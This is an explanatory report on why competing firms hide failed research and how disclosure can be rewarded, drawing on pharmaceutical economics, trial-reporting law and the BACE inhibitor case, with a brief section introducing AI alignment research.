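# Sharing negative results among competitors, from drug development to AI alignment

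## Why drug companies repeat each other's failures

A negative result is a finding that a drug, method or hypothesis did not work as hoped. Competing organisations regularly produce negative results but have little reason to publish them, so one company can spend years on an idea that another has already tried and dropped. Economists often use the pharmaceutical industry to illustrate this problem because its tests are slow and expensive and most of its candidates fail. Drug companies, regulators and non-profits have also set up several ways for companies to learn about competitors' failures. These may interest other industries with the same problem, including AI.

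### From target to approval

Work on a new drug usually starts with a target, the molecule in the body that the drug should act on. Researchers look for a compound that affects the target and test it in cells and animals. If the results are good enough, the company starts trials in people, which the review *Phase 0 trials/ Intra-Target-Microdosing (ITM) and the lung* divides into three phases. In phase I, a small number of healthy volunteers take rising doses, mainly to check safety. In phase II, a small group of patients with the disease take the drug, and the company usually gets its first real evidence of whether it works. Phase III tests the therapeutic dose in larger groups of patients. The company then asks a regulator, such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), for permission to sell the drug.

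About 10% of drug candidates that enter phase I eventually win approval, according to earlier analyses compiled in the review *Integration of microphysiological systems with computational and digital twin modeling*. The review estimates that a new drug takes 10 to 15 years and costs more than $1–2 billion, with about 75% of the cost coming from candidates that failed. IQVIA (2026), a company that sells data and trial services to drug makers, reports that success rates across the industry are holding steady, while development times have lengthened to match the longest of the past decade.

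Several companies often test the same target, partly because they read the same evidence. Human genetics is one of the strongest guides to which molecules matter in a disease, and much of the genetic data is public. The software paper *ct-validation* cites an estimate that drugs are about 2.6 times more likely to get from phase I to approval if their targets have genetic support. Companies that follow this evidence will tend to choose the same targets. Patents do not prevent this, because a patent on one molecule usually leaves competitors free to try a different molecule against the same target. *Rewarding Failure* (Guerra, Parisi and Sawicki, 2024), a law-and-economics paper, discusses Amgen v. Sanofi, a 2023 case in which the US Supreme Court rejected Amgen's claim to a whole class of antibodies that bind one protein. Amgen had described only 26 of them, out of millions of candidates.

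### Negative results, null results and dead ends

Suppose a company runs a phase II trial of an Alzheimer's drug, and patients who take it decline as fast as those who take a placebo. This is a null result, meaning the experiment detected no effect, either because there was none or because the test was too weak to detect it. If the trial was large enough that it would very probably have detected a useful benefit, the company has good grounds to regard the drug as a dead end, a line of research that at least one party has already found not to work. If the trial was small, the drug might still work. "Negative result" is a broader term that also covers trials in which a drug helped patients but proved too toxic to sell.

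Duplicated failure is the money and time one organisation spends on a dead end that another has already found. When two firms pursue the same approach at the same time, duplication in this sense begins only if one learns that the approach fails and the other carries on. A firm that repeats an inconclusive trial with more patients may be doing useful work.

People in the drug industry call knowledge "precompetitive" when rivals agree to share it because none of them expects to sell it. A better way to measure memory loss in a trial might qualify. A dead end is harder to classify, because nobody can sell it but a company may still gain if its rivals don't know about it.

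Nobody seems to have a good figure for how much duplicated failure costs. The 75% above covers every failure, including those that no rival could have warned about. In *The Role of Information in Innovation and Competition*, Akcigit and Liu (2013) claim that most of the cost and time of developing a drug comes from firms repeating each other's early failures. They cite a report by the industry's trade association but do not count any cases. They also note that US drug approvals per dollar of research fell by more than 90% between the early 1960s and the early 2000s, and they think this hints at duplication, though many other things could explain the fall.

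### Why the firm that knows stays silent

An example with invented figures shows why a firm might stay silent. Firm A has found that a certain type of compound does not work. Firm B is still working on it and plans to spend another $30 million. If A tells B, B saves the $30 million and moves its scientists into a different line of research that A is now pursuing, which lowers A's expected profit by $5 million. The table gives the outcomes in millions of dollars, compared with silence, and leaves out whatever B might earn in the new line.

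| A's choice | Effect on A | Effect on B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tell B for free | −5 | +30 | +25 |
| Sell the news for 12 | +7 | +18 | +25 |

A does better by staying silent than by disclosing for free, but its silence leaves the two firms together $25 million worse off. Both would be better off if the other firm paid A between $5 million and $30 million to disclose.

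News of a failed drug is hard to sell because the buyer cannot tell what the news is worth until it hears it, and then has no need to pay. The economist Kenneth Arrow described this problem in 1962. Firms with good news can get around it. As Guerra and colleagues explain, a small biotech company can tell a large one which disease its compound treats and how early tests went, but withhold the chemical structure until the buyer signs. This works because the buyer wants the right to sell the drug. A failed drug carries no such right, so once the buyer learns that the early tests went badly, it already has all the news.

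Guerra and colleagues add other obstacles. Companies do not advertise which lines they are pursuing, so a seller of bad news has trouble finding the buyers who need it. A contract that forbids the buyer to use the news without paying is close to unenforceable, because using it consists of not doing something, and a court would need something like an internal memo to prove why a company dropped a project. Patent law supplies a further reason for silence. US courts treat the failures of others as evidence that an invention was not obvious, so a firm that publishes its failure slightly improves the chance that the eventual winner gets a patent. (Late in a race the pressure can reverse. Once published failures have ruled out all but a few options, a court may find the remaining ones "obvious to try" and refuse the patent.)

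### The Akcigit and Liu model

In the toy example, firm A knows that the research line is a dead end and firm B does not. Akcigit and Liu study the case where neither firm knows at the start and each has to guess what the other has found.

Suppose two firms begin work on a risky line of research, which contains a drug worth Π with probability μ₀ and is otherwise a dead end. A safe line offers a smaller but certain prize π. The risky line is the better bet at the outset (μ₀Π > π), but the safe line is also worth pursuing (π > c, where c is the expected research cost of one finding). Each firm can work on one line at a time and cannot return to a line it has left. Each makes findings at random at its own constant rate λ, which is higher for the "strong" firm than for the "weak" one. The first firm to succeed on a line takes the whole prize. Successes are public because a firm needs something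 like a patent to collect the money, but dead ends stay private, and neither firm can see which line the other is working on.

If the firms pooled what they knew, their best plan would be to both stay on the risky line until either got an answer, then both move to the safe line. When they compete, the firm that finds a dead end says nothing and moves to the safe line, where it has no competitor until the other firm gives up too.

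The firm left behind has to interpret its rival's silence. If the risky line is good, the chance that the rival has announced nothing by time t is e^(−λt), where λ is the rival's rate, because any finding would have been a success and therefore public. If the line is a dead end, the chance of silence is higher, e^(−λt)(1 + λt), because the rival may have found the dead end, switched, and not yet succeeded on the safe line. Bayes' rule turns these into the firm's belief that the risky line is good:

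μ(t) = μ₀ / (1 + (1 − μ₀)λt)

The longer a rival stays silent, the less a firm believes that the line of research is good. This belief falls faster when the rival works quickly, since a quick rival with a good line would probably have announced something by now. A firm learns nothing from its own lack of findings, because good and bad answers arrive at the same rate in the model.

Two kinds of loss follow. The first is wasteful replication, in which a firm keeps spending on a line that its rival has privately found to be a dead end. The second is early abandonment. At some date T, the weak firm becomes so discouraged by its rival's silence that it leaves the risky line, although the rival may not have found anything yet and the line could still lead to a drug. The strong firm never leaves without an answer, so it loses only from replication, while the weak firm loses from both.

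Akcigit and Liu quantify this using the trade association's 2011 report. They set the chance that the risky line is good at 17%, its prize at $1.4 billion and the safe prize at $87 million. The weak firm then gives up after 36 months, when its belief in the line has dropped to about 6% on the formula above. For each successful risky drug, the firms together spend an average of 14.9 years and $499 million, compared with 11 years and $382 million if they share everything. The weak firm wastes about ten months when it gets stuck on a dead end its rival has already found, and the strong firm wastes about eleven. Almost all of the welfare loss they calculate comes from replication, but they note that early abandonment would matter much more if the calculation included the consumers who wait longer for the drug.

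These figures illustrate the model and are poor evidence about the real industry. The model has two firms, a single winner, and findings that always settle the question, so it cannot represent inconclusive trials.

If the safe line's prize, net of costs, is zero, a firm gives up nothing by announcing a dead end. But if the net prize is one dollar, both firms hide their dead ends, and the loss is $19.3 million, or 12% of what full sharing would have produced. A tiny reward would therefore be enough to get them to share, which is roughly what Akcigit and Liu find when they design a payment scheme.

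In the scheme, a mediator collects deposits from both firms before either has found anything. Either firm can report a dead end at any time and is then paid a fixed price from its rival's deposit. This avoids Arrow's problem because the buyer commits to the price before there is any news. Each price must be high enough that the firm would rather report at once than leave the scheme with a head start on the safe line. The two prices must also be balanced enough that neither firm expects to do worse inside the scheme than outside it. With a net prize of $10 million on the safe line, the lowest prices that work are about $4.7 million for the weak firm's report and $1.8 million for the strong firm's. The weak firm gets more because its disclosure brings a stronger competitor onto the safe line.

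Akcigit and Liu do not present the scheme as practical. The right prices depend on details that no real mediator would know. The scheme also relies heavily on firms being able to prove their dead ends, because a firm that could lie would collect the payment and steer its rival away from a good line of research.

### The worry that firms will wait

Instead of making the payments, a government could require firms to publish their failures. Firms might then hold back and let their rivals spend first. This cannot happen in the main version of Akcigit and Liu's model, because both firms start on the risky line of research together. Guerra and colleagues model firms that enter one after another, where each can see what happened to those before it.

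In one model, only one of several possible research paths leads to the drug. Suppose there are ten paths and every attempt gives a clear answer. The first firm has a 10% chance of picking the right path. If it fails publicly, the second firm chooses among the remaining nine and has a one in nine chance. But the second firm only gets a turn if the first one fails, which happens 90% of the time, so its overall chance is also 10%. The same holds for every later firm. Going first therefore carries no advantage, even though society gains most from the first attempt, because a failure there helps every firm that follows. Firms also invest too little when their turn comes, because they ignore what their failure would be worth to others.

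So firms in the model are indifferent about waiting and have no reason to prefer it. Guerra and colleagues acknowledge that firms could come to prefer either moving first or waiting. If firms have a fair idea of which path is most promising, the first mover takes the best one and waiting becomes a disadvantage. If each failure also teaches later firms how to judge the remaining paths, waiting becomes more attractive. The paper also cites research suggesting that patent races already push firms to spend too fast, in which case some delay would do no harm. The objection that firms may wait for rivals' results applies to any rule that forces disclosure, including the existing US duty to post trial results. How strong it is depends on whether firms act on a rival's public failure at all.

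### Proposals to reward disclosure

Guerra and colleagues compare how well four legal regimes deal with both waiting and underinvestment. Their baseline is the regime just described, where failures are public and nobody pays for them.

Trade secrecy removes the temptation to wait, because later firms learn nothing from earlier ones. US law protects negative findings as trade secrets, and the official comment on the Uniform Trade Secrets Act mentions costly research proving that a process will not work. But secrecy leads firms to duplicate each other's research again, and in the model it produces the lowest total investment of the four regimes. Information also still leaks, because a scientist who changes jobs can argue for one compound over another without disclosing that her old employer found the other one toxic.

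Subsidies do best. A firm that publishes its failure receives a payment equal to what the information is worth to the firms that come after it. With ten paths, five firms and a $1 billion prize, the formula gives about $44 million for the first failure, falling to about $24 million for the fourth and nothing for the fifth, because no firm comes after it. Firms then have good reason to start early, and everyone can use the information for free. However, somebody has to calculate these amounts, and a firm could claim the payment after a half-hearted attempt that established nothing. That problem would be worst early in the race, when the payments are largest.

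The remaining option is to give firms a property right in their failures that they can sell, which Guerra and colleagues call a "negative patent". A failing firm sells the right to the next entrant, which can resell it with its own failures if it also fails. How well this works depends on bargaining power. If sellers can extract the full value, the first firm has the correct incentives, though the cost of buying old failures still holds back later entrants. If buyers have all the power, the outcome is the same as with no reward.

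They also suggest some practical steps that don't require a new property right. A trusted go-between could look at the seller's finding and the buyer's plans, estimate what the finding is worth, and release it only when the buyer has agreed to pay. A database could list the general goal, cost and length of failed projects without giving the results. If nobody can value a finding in advance, the buyer could pay royalties on any product it later develops. On balance, they favour combining some secrecy protection with prizes that the government pays after the fact, so that the findings end up free to all. They mention a government buyout of failed-research secrets as one possible form, but leave its design to future work.

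The go-between is a reasonable answer to Arrow's problem and to the difficulty of finding a buyer, and the prizes address the worry about waiting. Neither provides a way to check that a firm's dead end is real, or to decide how large a failed trial has to be before it counts as a dead end. The model avoids this question by treating inconclusive results as worthless, but in practice some of the results companies could share would be inconclusive.

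### Alignment research

Alignment research aims to make AI systems reliably do what their developers and users intend. A project might test whether a new way of training a language model stops it from misleading people, and the method may well not help. Universities, non-profits and government institutes do some of this work. The companies that build the most capable systems, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, do a large share of it. These companies sell similar products to many of the same customers and compete to hire the same researchers.

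## Whether companies act on a rival's failed trial

Drug companies announce many of their failures, partly because their investors expect to hear about them. The news can lower a company's share price. Eli Lilly's fell 10.5% in a day in late 2016, when it reported that its Alzheimer's drug solanezumab had failed.

*Trials and Terminations* (Krieger, 2021) describes how news of failed trials gets out. Companies issue press releases, mention dropped drugs in financial filings, or remove them from the list of current projects on their websites. Commercial services watch for these changes and alert their subscribers, so competitors usually know that a project has ended, but often little else. An announcement may give only a general reason, such as poor efficacy or a safety problem, and a paper with the detailed results can take years to appear. Some projects end with no announcement, and the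 company goes on listing the drug as active long after its last trial.

Companies occasionally say that they stopped a trial because a competitor's drug failed. In spring 2018 Incyte announced that epacodastat, a cancer drug that blocks the enzyme IDO, had failed. NewLink Genetics then stopped a melanoma trial of its own IDO drug and cited that failure. Bristol-Myers ended three trials of an IDO drug obtained in a $1.25 billion acquisition. Few companies are this open about their reasons, so Krieger looked for the same pattern in data from the whole industry.

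### How Krieger measured the response

A company has a reason to continue developing its drug when a rival's drug for the same disease fails, because it now has one competitor fewer. But if both drugs act on the same target in the same way, the failure is evidence against the company's own drug, and so a reason to stop.

To separate these effects, Krieger used Cortellis, a commercial database that tracks drug development from public records. He studied about 10,600 phase II projects from 1997 to 2014, counting each drug once for every disease it was tested in. Two projects share a market if they treat the same disease, and they share a technology if they act on the same target in the same way, for example by blocking the same enzyme. He followed each project until the company dropped it, moved it to phase III, or kept it in phase II for eight years.

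He counted a rival's failure only if the rival's drug had reached phase II or III. He also left out failures that came after a drug using the same technology had been approved for the same disease, because that approval had already shown the approach could work.

The study compares projects whose companies have just heard about a rival's failure with projects of the same age, in the same disease area, whose companies have not. This is a difference-in-differences design, and it relies on failures arriving at different times for different projects. The outcome is the hazard rate, which is the chance that a project still running at the start of a quarter ends during it. Leaving out the adjustment for calendar time, the model is:

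h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(β₁M + β₂B + β₃T)

h₀(t) is the normal hazard for a project of that age in that disease area. M equals 1 for two quarters after the failure of a rival that shared only the market, and 0 otherwise. B is defined the same way for rivals that shared both market and technology, and T for rivals that shared only the technology. A coefficient of β multiplies the hazard by e^β.

| What the failed rival shared with the project | Projects that ever saw such a failure | Coefficient | Change in exit rate |
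|---|---|---|---|
| Disease only | 95% | −0.048 | No significant change |
| Technology only | 43% | 0.158 | Up 17% |
| Disease and technology | 11% | 0.739 | Up 109% |

Companies reacted most strongly to the rival failures that were most informative about their own drug. When Krieger grouped all rival failures together, he found no effect, because failures of drugs that shared only the disease with the company's own drug far outnumbered the others.

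He gives the technology-only rise as 18% in his introduction but 17% in his results section. For all same-technology failures together, he reports a 23% rise, but his coefficient of 0.274 works out to about 32%.

On average, a phase II project had a 1.2% chance of being dropped in any quarter, so the 109% increase raises it to only about 2.5%. At that rate, roughly 95 out of 100 projects would still be running, at least officially, six months after the closest kind of rival had failed.

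### Which companies react

Companies reacted to their closest rivals' failures within six months. They reacted less, but for longer, to rivals using the same technology for a different disease. When a rival using a different technology for the same disease dropped out, companies with few competitors were more likely to continue, as one would expect if they hoped to have the market nearly to themselves.

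For projects already in phase III, companies did not react to rivals' failures in phase II. Krieger's explanation is that a company relies less on public news as it collects more data on its own drug.

The typical project had about five rivals working on the same technology. Krieger found that companies whose projects had more than that barely reacted when one of those rivals failed in another disease, perhaps because they expected more evidence soon. These projects also had a 24% higher exit rate overall. Krieger thinks companies start riskier projects when they expect to learn from other companies' trials, since they can stop early if the news is bad.

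This bears on the worry that companies will hold back and let their rivals spend first. If Krieger is right, the prospect of learning from rivals draws companies into an area. He argues that waiting is expensive in this industry because it uses up a drug's patent life. Projects reacted by similar amounts whether they entered phase II before the failed rival, at about the same time, or after it. However, his study covers only projects that companies started, so it would miss a company that waited and never entered.

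### Could a shared cause explain the result?

Two companies that test the same bad idea may both fail at about the same time, even if neither knows about the other. In the data, this would look like one company learning from the other's failure, and Krieger ran several checks to rule it out.

The most useful check uses trial length. A typical phase II trial lasts about ten quarters, so a company that drops a drug in the first six or eight quarters usually does not have its own results yet. When Krieger looked only at these younger projects, the coefficient for the closest rivals stayed between 0.7 and 0.8. He got similar results after removing projects close to the end of their own trials.

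He also found no increase in exits in the three quarters before a rival's announcement. An increase would have suggested that the companies were responding to something else. Removing every project that shared a target with an approved drug made little difference. That matters because bad news about a drug already on sale could have hurt all the similar drugs at once.

Another possibility is that companies use a rival's failure as an excuse to close projects they had already abandoned. To test this, Krieger counted a project as ended from when the company stopped reporting work on it. This raised the average exit rate from 1.2% to 4% a quarter, but the pattern across types of rival stayed much the same.

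These checks strongly suggest that companies learn from their closest rivals. The evidence is weaker for rivals that share only the technology, because in the samples of younger projects the effect was about as large as before but no longer statistically significant. No check can fully rule out the possibility that a scientific finding discredited a target for everyone in the same quarter. Krieger thinks this is rare, since the basic science behind a drug in phase II is usually many years old.

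### How much money the news moves

Krieger also simulated what would have happened if companies had ignored the failures of rivals with the same technology. They would have dropped 129 fewer projects, or about 5%, and run an extra 1,683 project-quarters of phase II work. An average trial costs $13 million and lasts ten quarters, so the extra work would have cost about $2.2 billion.

The estimated saving averages about $120 million a year over 18 years, and the whole sum would pay for only one or two new drugs at the usual estimates of development costs. The true saving could be larger, because the figure leaves out the phase III trials that companies avoided. The simulation also assumes that companies would have started the same projects without public news of failures, but Krieger's own results cast doubt on this.

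He says the estimate cannot show whether the extra stops were wise. It measures how much spending companies moved after learning of a rival's failure, and some of that money might have led to a useful drug. It also does not measure how much companies still duplicated rivals' failures because they heard about them too late or not at all.

### Other evidence on learning from rivals

Other researchers are less sure that companies make good use of what they hear. Garzón-Vico, Rosier and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Failure and Success Experience on Drug Development*, studied 1,749 biological drugs that companies launched or dropped between 2000 and 2015. They asked whether a drug was more likely to reach the market when other companies had more experience in the same area of medicine.

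A drug was less likely to be dropped when other companies had more successes, and more likely to be dropped when they had more failures. When the number of other companies' phase III failures was one standard deviation higher, the estimated chance that a drug would be dropped rose from 93% to 96%. When a company had more phase III failures of its own, its later drugs were slightly less likely to be dropped. The study concludes that companies put real effort into analysing rivals' failures but that this does not improve their prospects.

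That conclusion goes further than the evidence. When a company learns from a rival's failure and drops its own doomed drug, this analysis counts that as a worse outcome. Some diseases are also harder to treat, so all companies working on them will fail more often. Garzón-Vico and colleagues control for past failure rates, but this may not remove the problem. They also define related drugs by area of medicine, while Krieger found that shared technology matters more.

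*Rival Signals and Project Selection*, by Panos Markou, Stylianos Kavadias and Nektarios Oraiopoulos, covers how the 15 largest drug companies chose which drugs to take into human trials, using 9,041 projects from 1999 to 2016. According to *Drug trials* (2023), Cambridge Judge Business School's summary of the research, companies were more likely to choose a project when a rival already had a similar drug in phase I or II. But these projects were no more likely to win approval unless a rival had successfully completed phase II for the same disease.

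This study shows that companies act on weak signals. A company that starts a project because a rival started one may also drop a project because a rival dropped one, whatever the rival's reason. The study is about rivals' progress, though, so it does not show how well companies interpret failures.

A 2007 US law made companies publish detailed trial results. In *Information Disclosure and Peer Innovation*, Hsu, Lee and colleagues (2024) found that companies then suspended more of their current projects and started fewer new ones. The researchers think the main reason was that companies learned from each other's failures. The effect was stronger in companies that were short of money.

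Wang, of the University of Hong Kong, studied a later change that extended the duty to trials of unapproved drugs. Companies started more trials from about a year after the change, but mainly on existing drugs. These findings may be compatible, because a company could start fewer new drug projects and still run more trials on drugs it already has. If that is what happened, more information about failures would push companies towards safer work.

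According to a summary of Hsu and colleagues' results by NEOMA, a business school, drugs developed after the 2007 law were safer but fewer, and patients lost 7.6 million years of healthy life as a result. That figure depends on what the missing drugs would have been, which nobody can observe, so it is only a rough indication that companies can react too strongly to bad news.

### The BACE inhibitors

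Several companies failed with the same idea for treating Alzheimer's disease, and the case is well documented. People with the disease have clumps of a protein called amyloid in their brains, and an enzyme called BACE makes one of the cuts that produce it. In 2012 researchers in Iceland reported that people with a rare mutation that reduces this cutting were less likely to develop Alzheimer's. Drugs that block the enzyme therefore looked promising, and at least five groups of companies took one into large trials.

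Krieger mentions these drugs as an example of how one failure can affect a whole field, but he wrongly includes solanezumab, an antibody that binds to amyloid. The dates and reasons in this table come from the companies' announcements.

| Drug | Companies | Stopped | Reason announced | When cognitive worsening became public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verubecestat, in mild to moderate disease | Merck | February 2017 | Virtually no chance of showing a benefit | Not part of the announcement |
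| Verubecestat, in early disease | Merck | February 2018 | Benefits unlikely to outweigh risks | October 2018, at a conference |
| Atabecestat | Janssen | May 2018 | Raised liver enzymes | October 2018, at the same conference |
| Lanabecestat | AstraZeneca and Lilly | June 2018 | Unlikely to meet its main goals | Less clear; full results in November 2019 showed no slowing of decline |
| Umibecestat | Novartis and Amgen | July 2019 | Worsening on some cognitive measures | July 2019, in the announcement |
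| Elenbecestat | Eisai and Biogen | September 2019 | Risks outweighed benefits | Not part of the announcement |

Merck's first failure did not stop anyone else, which was reasonable. The patients in that trial already had dementia, and many researchers thought a drug to prevent amyloid would have to be given earlier. Merck thought so too, and continued its trial in early disease for another year.

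The second failure was more informative because patients on the drug in Merck's early-disease trial did slightly worse on some measures of memory and thinking than patients on placebo. Merck stopped the trial in February 2018 but did not present this finding until October, so for eight months other companies knew that the drug had failed but not that it might be harming cognition. The *New England Journal of Medicine* published the full results in April 2019.

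Earlier sharing would have made little difference to Janssen or to AstraZeneca and Lilly, which stopped within about four months of Merck for their own reasons. Novartis and Amgen, and Eisai and Biogen, could have had the warning eight months sooner. It is unclear whether they would have acted on it, because they continued for nine and eleven months, respectively, after the October conference.

The other companies may have had good reasons to continue. Their drugs were different molecules, and only an independent monitoring committee can see the results of a blinded trial while it is running. So the members of the other trials' committees could have made the best use of Merck's data. If they had known which tests showed the worsening and how soon it began, they could have looked for the same thing in their own patients. The umibecestat trials had enrolled people who had no symptoms but were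 at high genetic risk, for whom even a small loss of memory mattered a great deal.

The companies mostly chose doses that cut amyloid production by more than half, and some researchers still think a lower dose might be safe and useful. Combining patient records from the trials, as later efforts in Alzheimer's disease have tried to do, would have been a quicker way to see whether harm rose with the dose than waiting for each company to publish separately.

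### What one failure proves

How much should a rival's failure change a company's mind? Bayes' rule gives a way to work this out. Suppose that companies think a target has a 30% chance of being good, meaning that a suitable drug acting on it would help patients. A trial can fail even if the target is good, because the drug is weak, the dose is wrong or the trial is too small. Suppose this happens 40% of the time. If the target is bad, the trial fails 95% of the time, and the other 5% are lucky results. After one failure, the chance that the target is good is:

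(0.30 × 0.40) / (0.30 × 0.40 + 0.70 × 0.95) = 0.12 / 0.785 ≈ 15%

If a second, independent trial also fails, the same calculation starts from 15% and gives about 7%. Each failure cuts the estimate by about half, but one failure is far from conclusive. Most trials fail anyway, and in this example the first has a 78% chance of failing.

Whether another trial is worth running depends on its cost. Suppose a trial costs $50 million, finding a drug for a good target is worth $1 billion, and the next trial has a 60% chance of success if the target is good. The table leaves out lucky results on bad targets, which later trials would usually expose.

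| Failures so far | Chance the target is good | Chance the next trial finds a useful drug | Expected value of that trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 18% | $180 million |
| 1 | 15% | 9% | $92 million |
| 2 | 7% | 4% | $42 million |
| 3 | 3% | 2% | $19 million |

The second trial is worth running even though the first one failed, so a company that knows about the first failure and tries again is doing useful replication. The third trial costs more than it is worth, so a company that knew about both failures would not run it. A company that had not heard about them would still see a 30% chance of success and an expected value of $180 million, and would go ahead, which is duplicated failure.

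Whether a repeat trial is replication or duplication here depends mostly on what the company knew when it decided to run it, and whether the question was still open enough to justify the cost. It also depends on the drug's value and the cost of a trial. If a drug for the disease were worth $3 billion, even the third trial would be a good investment. If a trial instead cost $100 million, the second would be a poor one.

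The details of a failed trial can matter as much as the failure itself. Suppose the first company publishes enough to show that its drug acted strongly on the target, at a sensible dose, in a large trial. A good target would fail such a test perhaps 15% of the time, so a rival's belief that the target is good falls from 30% to 6%. If the details show that the trial was small and would have missed a good drug 70% of the time, the belief falls only to 24%. If the drug never reached the target, the trial provides no evidence about the target, and the belief should stay at 30%. A press release that reports only a lack of efficacy leaves rivals to guess which case applies.

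The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent, and the BACE trials were not. With the numbers above, five failed drugs would lower the belief to below 1%. But if they all failed because the companies blocked too much of the enzyme, the later failures mostly repeated the first one and gave little evidence about lower doses. A company that wants to test a target again learns more by changing whatever the earlier trials had in common.

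### When a failure kills a good idea

If everyone gives up after the first failure, some good targets will be lost. Of 100 targets like the one above, 30 are good. The first round of trials finds 18 of these and misses 12. If companies drop every target that fails, they lose all 12. If they run one more trial on each failed target, they find about 7 more good ones and lose 5. Sharing failures saves money by discouraging further trials, but this can also cause companies to miss more good targets, especially if they overreact.

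Statins could have been lost if Merck had stopped when a rival's drug failed. In the late 1970s the Japanese company Sankyo developed compactin, which lowered cholesterol in animals, but dropped it because of adverse effects. Merck went ahead with a chemically similar compound, lovastatin, which in 1987 became the first statin to win approval. Frankel, Krieger and colleagues (2025) use this case to introduce a broader finding in *Evaluation and Learning in R&D Investment*. They linked about 17,600 drug candidates to later drugs with similar molecules and found that most of the revenue from those later drugs came from ones that followed failed candidates.

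This is partly because most candidates fail, so failed drugs would account for much of the total even if each one contributed little. The later company may also have developed a similar molecule without learning anything from the earlier one. Still, the result suggests that a drug's failure doesn't necessarily end its line of research. Frankel and colleagues found that companies in areas with a lot of competing research took fewer novel drugs into trials, which fits their argument that companies invest less in learning when rivals share the benefit.

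Safety failures are especially hard for other companies to interpret. Krieger cites an analysis of 142 projects at AstraZeneca, in which about half of the safety failures in human trials came from the drug's effect on its target and the other half from unintended effects elsewhere in the body. A failure caused by the effect on the target is a warning to everyone working on that target, while one caused by an unintended effect may concern only one molecule.

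In December 2006 Pfizer found that torcetrapib, a heart drug on which it had spent $800 million, increased the risk of death. As Garzón-Vico and colleagues describe, AstraZeneca and several other companies dropped their drugs for the same target, a protein called CETP. Merck slowed its own programme to study the biology, and its drug did not raise blood pressure as Pfizer's had. In a large trial, Merck's drug reduced heart attacks and similar events only slightly, and in 2017 the company decided not to seek approval. The companies that stopped in 2006 had therefore avoided a poor investment, but they could not have known this from Pfizer's result alone, because it did not show whether the target or Pfizer's molecule caused the harm.

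## ClinicalTrials.gov and the legal duty to report results

Companies decide how much to put in a press release, but for many trials US law also requires a public summary of the results, whatever they show. The trial's sponsor must post it on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry run by the US National Library of Medicine. The sponsor is usually the company developing the drug but can be a university, a hospital or a government agency.

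### How the duty arose

In 1997 Congress told sponsors to register trials of drugs for serious or life-threatening diseases, and the registry opened to the public in February 2000. Registration disclosed that a trial existed but not how it turned out. In 2004 New York's attorney general sued GlaxoSmithKline, alleging that it had hidden trials in which its antidepressant Paxil failed to help children. The same year, a group of leading medical journals announced that they would publish a trial only if its sponsor had registered it at the start. *Disclosure and the Pace of Drug Development*, by Cunningham, Ederer and colleagues, reports that registrations rose 73% as soon as that policy took effect.

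The FDA Amendments Act of 2007 went further and made sponsors post summary results for many trials from phase II onwards, but only if the FDA had approved the drug. Most drugs that fail in phase II are never approved for anything, so the law missed most of the failures that a rival would want to see. It did cover failed trials of approved drugs against new diseases.

The US health department, HHS, closed this gap with a regulation known as the final rule (42 CFR Part 11), which took effect on 18 January 2017. Sponsors must now post results for unapproved drugs too, if the trial finished collecting data on its main outcome on or after that date. In 2020 a federal court extended the duty to some older trials, but only where the FDA had approved the drug after the trial ended. A company whose drug failed in a 2015 trial and was then dropped still doesn't have to post the results.

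### Which trials count

*Clinical Trials Registration and Results Information Submission* (eCFR, 2016) covers a drug trial if it assigns treatments to participants, tests a product that the FDA regulates, and is in any phase except phase I. The trial must also have at least one site in the United States, involve an investigational new drug application (a request for permission to test an unapproved drug in people), or use a drug exported from the US for a trial elsewhere. A trial without a placebo group can qualify, because the rule treats any trial with a pre-specified outcome measure as controlled.

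The rule's exclusion of phase I trials does the most to let companies repeat one another's failures. About 30% of drugs that enter phase I go no further, some because of side effects that a similar drug might share. Cunningham and colleagues, using a commercial database, found public results for only 21% of companies' phase I trials, compared with 71% in phase II and 80% in phase III. The rule also excludes all cell and animal studies, and foreign trials with no US link.

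### What a record contains

Sponsors must register a trial within 21 days of enrolling the first participant. The entry names the drug and the disease, describes the design, and gives the expected number of participants and completion date. It also lists each primary and secondary outcome measure and how and when each will be measured. A rival can therefore see what a company is testing and roughly when it will finish, long before there are any results.

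After the trial, the sponsor adds the number of people who started and finished in each group, their characteristics at the start, the results for every primary and secondary outcome, and the side effects and deaths. Since 2017 it must also post the full protocol and statistical analysis plan. The sponsor reports results as group totals and averages and, as HHS noted when it issued the rule, does not have to submit data on individual patients.

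Sponsors who submit false or misleading information to ClinicalTrials.gov face fines and possibly prosecution, so a negative result posted there is more credible than a private tip from a competitor.

### The deadline and the certificate of delay

Results are due one year after the primary completion date, the day the last participant was examined or treated for the main outcome. The same deadline applies to a trial that stops early.

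A sponsor can delay reporting results by filing a certificate. According to the National Library of Medicine, the drug must have had no FDA approval for any use before the primary completion date, and the sponsor must intend to continue developing it and to seek approval, now or later. The results are then due 30 days after the earliest of several events, including FDA approval, a letter in which the FDA ends its review without approving the drug, and, according to the regulation's text on the website CustomsMobile, the withdrawal of an application that the company does not resubmit within 210 days. If none of these happens, the results are due no later than two years after the sponsor filed the certificate, according to the National Library of Medicine.

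A company that has given up on its drug cannot honestly sign the certificate. But intentions are hard to check, and many companies with a failed trial do hope to try the drug at another dose or against another disease. The events that end a delay early all concern an application to the FDA, so a company that files a certificate in good faith and drops the drug a year later, without applying for approval, can still wait until the two-year limit to report.

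### A dated example

Suppose company A's phase II trial of an unapproved drug fails when company B is about to test a different molecule against the same target. B's trial will cost $13 million and last 30 months, the averages that Krieger used. The National Library of Medicine has 30 days to publish the results it receives.

| Date | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| 15 January 2024 | Examines its last patient for the main outcome | Preparing its trial |
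| February 2024 | Announces that the drug did not work | Reads the announcement |
| 1 April 2024 | | Starts phase II |
| 15 January 2025 | Must submit results or have filed a certificate | Nine months into phase II |
| 14 February 2025 | Last date for publication without a certificate | Ten months into phase II |
| 1 October 2026 | | Finishes phase II |
| December 2026 | | Decides whether to start phase III |
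| 15 January 2027 | Must submit results if it filed a certificate on the last possible day | Committed to phase III, or out |
| 14 February 2027 | Last date for publication with a certificate | |

If A files no certificate, B sees the details with about 65% of its own trial still to run. Stopping then would save B roughly $8 million, assuming it spends evenly over time. If A files one, the results appear two months after B's decision on phase III, too late to save B any money. An extension, which sponsors can request for good cause, would delay the results further.

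B would need the results by 1 April 2024 to avoid starting its trial, so A would have to publish within eleven weeks of its last examination. The law doesn't require reporting nearly that quickly. The registry is more useful to a company that takes up the same target a year or two later, because it can read A's record before spending anything on its own trial.

### How many sponsors comply

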